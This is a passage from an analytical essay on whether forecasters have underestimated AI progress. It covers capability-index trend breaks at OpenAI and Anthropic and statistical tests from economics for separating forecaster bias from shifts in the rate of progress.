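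In a November 2026 comment on the forum thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the writer nostalgebraist disputes the cause, noting that the 2024 break in the ECI was a break in OpenAI's models, which then set most of the records. Anthropic's models show no such break until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. If reinforcement learning doubled OpenAI's pace in 2024, the simplest explanation is that Anthropic got the same gain a year later, not that the industry's best models sped up twice and are now improving at four times the old rate.

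On Epoch AI's scale, the score of Anthropic's best model rose from 119 with Claude 2 in July 2023 to 127 with Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, and to 146 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, about 12 points a year in both periods. The score of OpenAI's best model rose from 128 with GPT-4o in May 2024 to 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025, more than 17 points a year.

This account does not easily explain the size of Anthropic's later speed-up. According to dprkay, METR's new trend for AECI is about 29 points a year. If AECI uses the same units as the ECI, that is far faster than OpenAI's models improved even after their break, and a late copy of OpenAI's gain should not be so much larger than the original. But Anthropic builds AECI itself, and the units may differ.

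If a late gain from reinforcement learning caused the speedup, Anthropic's trend should stay straight or become less steep in 2027. If AI is doing a growing share of the research, the trend should keep getting steeper, and other companies that use AI in the same way should speed up too. One year of data from one company cannot distinguish these explanations, and METR's evidence is about well-specified tasks, the kind on which the earlier break also appeared.

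If METR's central estimate is right, people close to the research also underestimated the acceleration. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team did not foresee a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

### A total can speed up when none of its parts does

Revenue trends also differ between single companies and the industry. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025, and at a rate of eight times a year in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three to four times a year and Anthropic about ten times, so combined growth sped up as Anthropic's share rose.

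Suppose one company has revenue of 10 that grows 3.5-fold a year, and another has revenue of 1 that grows tenfold a year. Their total revenue goes from 11 to 45, 222.5 and then about 1,429. The total's yearly growth factor rises from 4.1 to 4.9 and then 6.4, although neither company's growth rate has changed. A forecaster who assumes the total will keep growing at its latest rate will guess too low every year, but forecasting each company separately gives exactly the right total.

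This helps to explain why the AI Digest respondents underestimated 2025. Their median forecast roughly continued the trend in the total, implying growth of 3.4 times after 3.2 times the year before, but growth sped up. Whether they could have predicted this depends on whether, at the end of 2024, Anthropic's tenfold growth looked likely to last. Fast growth from a small base usually slows, so doubting that it would last would have been reasonable.

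### Which underestimates the break can explain

The 2024 break came too late to explain the misses in the forecasts that first drew attention to underestimates. Hypermind's forecasters had their largest miss, on MATH, in June 2022, nine months before the earliest date in Epoch AI's interval for the break. GPT-4 set the MMLU record that beat their forecast for June 2023. It came out in March of that year, and the ECI hardly moved for almost a year after its release.

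An earlier acceleration might have gone unnoticed. The ECI's data starts in December 2021, after Hypermind's forecasters had made their predictions, so it cannot show whether progress was faster in 2022 than in the years before. METR's series goes back to 2019 and showed a smooth trend through that period, but it includes only three models from before 2023. The direct measurements provide no evidence that a change in the general rate of progress caused the MATH miss, but they are too sparse to rule it out.

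The break fits the later underestimates in mathematics and programming better. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament who gave AI little chance of a gold medal at the Olympiad could not have foreseen the reasoning models that later raised scores on checkable mathematics. But they had already underestimated scores on MATH and MMLU, so the break can explain at most part of their record.

Acceleration is a poor excuse for the LEAP panel's time-horizon forecast, which followed METR's older trend. METR had published its faster doubling times in January 2026, and Epoch AI published its comparison of the eight curves on 16 April, four days before the survey opened.

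## Statistical models that separate forecaster bias from a change in the trend

The LEAP panel's time-horizon error is fairly easy to attribute to the panel, but most cases are less clear. Economists have studied the same problem in professional forecasts since the 1960s, and their formal tests check for patterns in forecast errors that the forecaster could have corrected. But a change in the trend can produce the same patterns, so separating it from bias requires a model that includes both.

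### Tests of the errors

The simplest test is whether chance could explain how far the mean error over many forecasts is from zero. The standard error, which is the standard deviation of the errors divided by the square root of their number, measures how far chance usually moves the mean. For the four benchmarks with percentage scores in the AI Digest survey, the mean error is about +6.6 points and the standard error is 6.0, so chance could easily have produced a mean error that large.

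A mean error of zero doesn't show that forecasts are sound. Suppose a forecaster expects gains of 10 and 30 points on two benchmarks, and the gains turn out to be 0 and 40. The errors cancel, but the forecaster has clearly underestimated how much the two benchmarks differ. Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, proposed a test that detects this mistake too. It fits a straight line through past forecasts and outcomes:

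outcome = a + b × forecast + remainder.

If the forecasts are sound, the intercept a is close to 0 and the slope b is close to 1. If a is 5 and b is 1, outcomes are typically five points above the forecasts, whether the forecasts are high or low. In the example of the two benchmarks, b is 2 and a is −20.

The same line shows how much of the error a forecaster could have removed. Mincer and Zarnowitz divide the average squared error into a part due to the mean error, a part due to a slope other than 1, and a remainder that no straight-line correction can reduce. One set of forecasts of US consumer spending from 1953 to 1963 averaged $287.6 billion, while actual spending averaged $296.4 billion. The mean error accounted for 76% of the average squared error, so adding $8.8 billion to every forecast would have removed that share.

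Such a correction improves future forecasts only if the process behind the numbers stays basically the same, as Mincer and Zarnowitz point out.

For yes-or-no questions, one can fit a similar line to the log-odds of the forecasts. Prieto (2023) did this in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* for 23 resolved questions from the earlier series of 2019 and 2020. The slope was about 2, which suggests that the forecasters were underconfident, with probabilities too close to 50%, but the uncertainty range included a slope of 1.

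These tests are more informative when applied to growth than to levels. Last year's level of a steadily growing series predicts most of this year's, so even a poor forecaster gets a slope near 1. In one of Mincer and Zarnowitz's sets of forecasts for US national product, the slope was 0.95 for levels and 0.68 for yearly changes. Company revenue and time horizons also grow strongly, so a good match between forecast and actual levels is weak evidence that forecasters judged the growth rate well.

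Mincer and Zarnowitz also found a pattern much like the one in AI. Forecasters underestimated 43 of 64 increases in national product. Chance alone would produce that many only 0.4% of the time, though this figure is too low because the 64 forecasts came from eight groups predicting the same few years. Forecasters also underestimated most increases in consumer spending, but not in business investment, which fluctuates more. Mincer and Zarnowitz concluded that forecasters are conservative about growth in series with a strong upward trend.

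Looking only at the most surprising years is misleading in the same way as looking only at the technologies that improved fastest. Outcomes vary more than sound forecasts do, so forecasts for years of exceptionally fast progress will usually be too low, whether or not forecasters are biased.

### Tests of the revisions

Predictable revisions are a sign of slow updating. In *Forecasting Efficiency*, Nordhaus (1987) tested for them by checking whether each revision correlates with earlier ones. A positive correlation means that upward revisions tend to follow upward revisions. Nordhaus ran 51 such tests on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and 50 showed a positive correlation.

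Metaculus forecasts do much better on this test. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* looked at about 1,000 yes-or-no questions on all subjects. On the questions with the most predictions, the correlation between one day's change in the forecast and the next day's was roughly 0.1, and it disappeared after two days. On questions with few predictions, a rise was more likely to be followed by a fall, probably because one person's odd forecast moves a small crowd's median until others correct it.

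A forecaster who updates correctly can still revise in one direction many times in a row. A reader of that analysis gave the example of rolling a ten-sided die once a day and asking whether a zero will come up within ten days. The correct probability starts at 65%. If no zero appears, it falls every day, to 61%, 57%, 52% and eventually 0%. The forecast is sound because each roll also had a 10% chance of raising the probability to 100%. Questions about whether AI will do something by a certain date work the same way, so a fair test for slow updating must include the questions that resolved yes as well as those on which the probability slowly declined.

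The most useful test for telling a constant lean from slow updating comes from Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*. It compares the error with the forecaster's latest revision:

error = a + b × latest revision + remainder.

A forecaster who always guesses five points too low has an intercept a of 5 and a slope b of 0, because the error is the same however much the forecast was revised. A forecaster who updates too slowly has a positive slope. If they close a share g of the gap between their forecast and the best available one, the revision is g times the gap and the remainder is (1 − g) times the gap, so the slope is (1 − g)/g. Closing half the gap gives a slope of 1, and closing a quarter gives a slope of 3.

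Farmer and colleagues applied this regression to the professional interest-rate forecasts described earlier. The slope was 0.62 for forecasts three quarters ahead, which corresponds to closing a little over three fifths of the gap each quarter. The Congressional Budget Office's forecasts of economic growth four and five years ahead had slopes of about −1.6 and −1.5, meaning that when the office raised such a forecast, it usually raised it too far.

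These growth forecasts also show that a test of the mean error can miss a problem that a Mincer–Zarnowitz regression detects. Their mean error was not significantly different from zero at any horizon, but the regression slope was 0.94 one year ahead and 0.03 three years ahead. Actual growth was therefore no higher in years for which the office had predicted strong growth three years earlier.

The slope also depends on whose forecasts go into the regression. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020) report in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* that individual forecasters typically overreact to news while the average forecast underreacts. For example, if news justifies raising a forecast by 10 points, but only half of a panel has seen it and those people raise their forecasts by 12, the average rises by only 6. The panel underreacts even though everyone who saw the news overreacted.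 Most published AI forecasts are crowd medians, which could behave in the same way, so a positive slope for the crowd would not show that its members were slow to learn.

Sound forecasters who are still learning a new trend fail all four tests for a while.

| Test | What it measures | Sound forecasts, stable trend | Sound forecasts after progress speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error | Average of outcome minus forecast | 0 | Positive |
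| Mincer–Zarnowitz | Line through forecasts and outcomes | Intercept 0, slope 1 | Outcomes mostly above the forecasts |
| Nordhaus | Correlation between successive revisions | 0 | Positive, as forecasters raise their estimates step by step |
| Coibion–Gorodnichenko | Relation of the error to the latest revision | Intercept 0, slope 0 | Slope positive |

Farmer and colleagues show that these patterns depend on what forecasters believed at the start. In simulations where the economists knew the true process, forecasters who initially thought that changes in interest rates would fade too quickly underreacted. Those who thought the changes would last too long overreacted, and those whose starting beliefs were right passed the tests. After 70 years of data, the simulated forecasters' estimates of how long changes last were still far from the truth.

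### How much evidence a run of misses provides

The tests also assume that each forecast adds separate evidence, but errors on AI benchmarks often share a cause. Suppose there are n questions and r is the average correlation between their errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical apart from size. For estimating the mean error, the questions provide as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

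independent questions. The formula follows from the variance of an average. When errors are independent, averaging n of them divides the variance by n, but the part of the luck that all the questions share does not average out.

Ten questions whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 therefore count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent questions. Adding more questions of the same kind hardly helps, because the total can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which here is 2. The 69 resolved questions in Prieto's analysis would count as about nine even if their errors had an average correlation of only 0.1. Prieto used a regression to compare forecasts of benchmarks with forecasts of the other three kinds, and each difference had less than a 1% probability of arising by chance. That calculation treated every question as independent, so the true probabilities are probably higher.

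The same correlation makes an unbroken run of underestimates less surprising. If ten sound median forecasts were independent, all ten would be too low once in 1,024 times. With a correlation of 0.5, it happens once in 11 times. At that correlation, each error behaves like a random number specific to the question minus a random number shared by all the questions, with all the numbers drawn from the same distribution. All ten forecasts are too low only if the shared number is the smallest of the 11, and each number is equally likely to be the smallest. For four forecasts, the chance is one in five, compared with one in 16 if they were independent.

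Correlation among the errors also weakens the AI Digest result. The standard error of 6.0 points came from the scatter among the four errors, which does not reflect any luck the errors share. If the correlation were 0.5, the standard error would be 13.5 points, about twice the mean error.

Questions from different subjects provide more evidence than the same number from one subject. Suppose five of the ten questions are about AI benchmarks and five are about climate technology, with a correlation of 0.5 within each subject and none between them. They then count as 3.3 independent questions, nearly twice as many as ten questions about AI alone. Adding forecasters does not have the same effect, because if 400 people answer one question, their individual mistakes partly cancel, but they are all scored against the same outcome.

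In a single year, forecaster bias is indistinguishable from luck that affects all the AI questions. If a new training method raises every score, every score may exceed its forecast, just as it would if every forecaster were biased toward low estimates. Separating the two takes several years of forecasts, because shared luck will be good in some years and bad in others, while a constant bias persists. The number of separate years therefore matters more than the number of questions for judging bias on AI benchmarks.

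### Bias, noise and information

The statistical model in *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) separates three influences on a forecast. Bias is a systematic lean, information is what the forecaster knows that bears on the outcome, and noise is variation unrelated to the outcome.

Two tosses of a fair coin illustrate the difference between bias, information and noise. Suppose a forecaster must give the probability of two heads. Before either toss, the correct answer is 25%. A biased forecaster who thinks that heads come up 60% of the time answers 36%. An informed forecaster who has seen the first toss answers 50% or 0%, depending on how it landed. A noisy forecaster mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one, and so also answers 50% or 0%. The noisy answers average 25%, so this forecaster has no bias, but the variation in the answers is unrelated to the outcome.

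In the full model, an event happens if the sum of many hidden signals is above zero. Each forecaster forms an impression of that sum. Bias is the average gap between the impression and the true sum, information is how much the two vary together, and noise is the remaining variation in the impression. Satopää and colleagues consider it difficult, and arguably impossible, to tell bias from noise in forecasts of a single event. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance to something that then happens, the reason may be bias, a careless guess or bad luck.

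They fitted the model to forecasts from a geopolitical tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015, with every question phrased so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo. Participants without training overestimated how often things would change, while superforecasters had a bias close to zero. Superforecasters therefore had no strong habit of expecting too little change in geopolitics that they could have carried over to AI, though they could still have such a habit with trends that grow exponentially.

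The model also shows that the average error in probabilities mixes bias with noise. For events that happen 21% of the time, and with values like those the researchers used to simulate untrained forecasters, the model's formulas give an average forecast of about 41%. With the bias removed and the noise left in, the average is still 28%. Noise pulls the average forecast of a rare event toward 50%, so noisy forecasters can appear to overestimate its probability. In questions about rare AI breakthroughs, that effect could hide part of a tendency to guess low.

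Early AI forecasts on Metaculus were much too confident, but their errors had no common direction. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* looked at 16 resolved questions about quantities with clear implications for the speed or safety of AI. Eight outcomes showed faster or less safe progress than forecast, and eight showed slower or safer progress. Only two outcomes fell within the middle half of the forecast distribution, where about eight should have been. If the forecasts were well calibrated and the questions independent, two or fewer would fall there about once in 480 tries.

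Measuring bias this way takes many questions. In a simulation, the estimates were uncertain with few questions and moved toward the true values as the number grew from 10 to 200. The real comparisons each used between 87 and 191 questions. The model also assumes that questions are independent, apart from what the forecasters' skills have in common. That was a fair approximation for the tournament, because its questions ranged from bond yields to Arctic sea ice and forecasts on pairs of events had an average correlation of 0.12. AI benchmarks are far more closely linked, and only a few dozen questions about them have resolved.

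### A joint model of progress and forecasters

Ho and colleagues model only the trend in AI capability, and Satopää and colleagues model only the forecasters. Farmer and colleagues model forecasters learning about a drifting quantity, but their forecasters have no bias. Nobody appears to have published a joint model of progress and bias fitted to AI forecasts. The model below combines parts of the existing models, and its numbers are examples rather than estimates.

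Measure progress on a scale where steady progress is a straight line, such as doublings of the time horizon. Then

- level this year = level last year + rate this year;
- rate this year = rate last year + change in the rate;
- forecast = level last year + rate the forecaster believes in + personal bias + noise.

The change in the rate is usually close to zero, but it can be large in a year when the trend breaks. The personal bias is negative for someone who habitually shades forecasts down. Subtracting the forecast from the level gives

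error = (true rate − believed rate) − personal bias − noise.

The forecast error alone cannot separate the believed rate from the bias. A forecast of 2.2 doublings could come from someone who believes in 2.2, or from someone who believes in 2.35 and shades it down by 0.15. Estimating the different terms takes different kinds of data.

The true rate of progress can be estimated from benchmark scores, because they do not depend on what anyone predicted. The rate a forecaster believes in is harder to estimate, since nobody can observe it directly. One option is to assume that forecasters learn from past scores by a stated rule, and to treat any difference from that rule as bias or noise. Another is to ask each person for forecasts at several horizons. If someone believes in a rate that is too low, their error grows with the horizon, while a constant bias adds the same error at every horizon.

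By this measure, the errors in the interest-rate forecasts in Farmer and colleagues' study seem to come from a mistaken rate of change. The forecasts were too high by 0.18, 0.34, 0.52 and 0.70 percentage points at one, two, three and four quarters ahead, almost exactly in proportion to the horizon. Hypermind's 2021 forecasts for MATH give a similar result. In log-odds, the forecasters expected a gain of 0.67 in the first year and the same average yearly gain over all four years. They were no more cautious about the near term than about later years, so their error was in the rate. Whether a rate of 0.67 was biased depends on what they could have known at the time.

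Averaging a person's errors over repeated forecasts cancels the noise and leaves their personal bias. Comparing people who answer the same question also helps, because a surprise in the outcome affects all of their errors equally. Subtracting one person's error from another's therefore removes the surprise, but the difference doesn't show who was wrong.

Forecasts on other subjects show whether a forecaster's bias is general or specific to AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the same people's forecasts were too low on AI and too high on climate technology. A model that gives each forecaster a single bias across all subjects could not fit both. A model with a separate bias for each forecaster in each subject would fit, but then the climate forecasts would not help estimate the AI bias, and only repeated AI forecasts could identify it.

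An older study of exchange rates comes close to separating bias from a change in the trend. In the early 1980s, currency markets repeatedly underestimated the dollar's future value. *Changing Beliefs and Systematic Rational Forecast Errors with Evidence from Foreign Exchange* simulated people who did not immediately believe that a tightening of US monetary policy would last, and who learned about it rationally. Their learning accounted for about half of the underestimate. Bias may or may not explain the other half.

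### A worked example in doublings per year

Suppose the time horizon of the best AI doubles 1.7 times a year, or about every seven months. The rate then jumps to 3.0 doublings a year, or one every four months, and stays there for two years. Simple extrapolation predicts 1.7 for the first year and 2.35 for the second, halfway between the old and new rates. Forecasters predict 1.7 and then 2.2.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
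|---|---|---|
| Actual rate | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Simple extrapolation | 1.7 | 2.35 |
| Forecasters | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Error of simple extrapolation | 1.3 | 0.65 |
| Error of the forecasters | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Forecasters' error beyond the rule | 0 | 0.15 |

The rule, which involves no human judgement or caution, has a mean error of 0.975 doublings a year, so the forecasters' mean error of 1.05 is weaker evidence of serious bias than it looks. The forecasters' second-year error is only 0.15 larger than the rule's, and the rest of it comes from the jump in the rate.

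Now suppose the rate is steady, as in World A. It stays at 1.7 and forecasters predict 1.2 every year, so the whole error of 0.5 is bias. The mean error is less than half as large as in the first case, although these forecasters are much more biased.

The two cases need different corrections. If the forecasters who always say 1.2 add their mean error of 0.5, their next forecast will be right. If the forecasters in the first case have learned the rule by a third year, they will say about 2.7. Adding their mean error of 1.05 would give 3.75, which is 0.75 too high, while the uncorrected forecast is 0.3 too low.

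How confidently one can call 0.15 a bias depends on the noise in the forecasts. Suppose the gap between a group's forecast and the rule varies around its average by about 0.3 from year to year. Detecting an average gap of 0.15 at the usual threshold of two standard errors would then take 16 years, while a gap of 0.5 would take two. Comparing forecasts with the rule detects bias sooner than comparing them with outcomes, because the unpredictable part of progress affects both errors equally and cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

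### Choosing the learning rule

The split between bias and trend change depends heavily on the learning rule. The worked example gives equal weight to the old rate and the latest year, but other weights are also defensible and lead to different conclusions about the same forecasters.

| Weight on the latest year | Rule's forecast for year 2 | Rule's error | Forecasters' error beyond the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
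| 11.5%, as Edge and colleagues used for US productivity | 1.85 | 1.15 | −0.35 |
| 50% | 2.35 | 0.65 | +0.15 |
| 100% | 3.0 | 0 | +0.8 |

The forecasters were bolder than the cautious rule, but all of their second-year error counts as bias if they are compared with the rule that accepts the new rate immediately.

The right weight depends on how often the rate makes a lasting change and how much it varies temporarily. In a standard model where the rate takes a random step every year and each yearly figure also includes temporary noise, the best long-run weight w satisfies

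w² / (1 − w) = variance of the lasting steps / variance of the temporary noise.

The right weight is 50% if the variance of the lasting steps is half that of the noise, and 11.5% if it is about 1.5% of the noise variance.

AI researchers have little data from which to estimate these variances. Epoch AI found one break in its capabilities index between December 2021 and December 2025. If breaks happen at random, one in four years is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one every 160 years to more than one a year. The more frequent a forecaster believes breaks are, the more readily they should treat a good year as a new rate of progress rather than luck. One break is too few to determine the true frequency, so a joint model's results will largely reflect what its builder assumed.

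A sound forecaster may also underestimate progress repeatedly by allowing for a slowdown that doesn't happen. Suppose progress runs at 3.0 doublings a year, and there is a 20% chance each year that a shortage of computing power will cut it to 1.0. The mean forecast is 2.6. In every year without a shortage, the forecast is 0.4 too low, and the errors look like bias until the shortage comes. Economists call this the peso problem, after the Mexican currency market where they first noticed it. It affects a median forecast much less, because the median stays near 3.0 unless the chance of a slowdown approaches one half. So the problem matters more for forecasters who lower their estimates to allow for risks than for those who report a true median.

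### Changes in the tests and in the panels

The joint model also assumes that AI capability is measured the same way every year. Costa (2026) points out in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* that this assumption often fails. Costa compared seven AI systems that METR had measured with both its original and its revised tasks. One doubling on the original tasks corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the revised ones, with an interval from 1.02 to 1.39.

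A forecaster who correctly expects 1.7 doublings a year on the original tasks will therefore see about 2.05 on the revised ones. The error of 0.35 comes entirely from the change of tasks and is larger than the bias in the worked example. At the ends of Costa's interval, the error would be 0.04 or 0.66. A joint model without a separate term for the new version would attribute this error to acceleration or bias.

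The conversion between versions can also depend on the scale. Costa compared six systems on MMLU and its successor, MMLU-Pro. Scores were lower on MMLU-Pro by about the same amount for each system in log-odds, but by varying amounts in percentage points. That favours fitting such a model in log-odds, though six systems provide only weak evidence.

*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* warns that an aggregate forecast can move solely because different people are answering. Suppose a panel of ten has five members who expect 1.7 doublings a year and five who expect 3.0, for an average of 2.35. If three of the sceptics leave, the average rises to 2.63 although nobody has changed their mind. In a regression of errors on revisions, that rise would look like a response to news. The visualization includes only people who have made at least two forecasts. LEAP's comparison of 264 people who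 answered the same question twice avoids the problem in a similar way, but it leaves out anyone who dropped out, and people may drop out because the news proved them wrong.

Finally, a bias may not last long enough to use. *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?* describes work with the economist Roman Frydman that tested whether the relationships in two common regressions of forecast errors stay the same over the years. They changed, which led to the conclusion that professional forecasters do not keep repeating the same errors. Superforecasters and AI experts have also changed places on some questions since 2022. If biases drift as the rate of progress does, the joint model needs a second quantity that varies over time, and a few years of AI forecasts contain too little information to estimate both.
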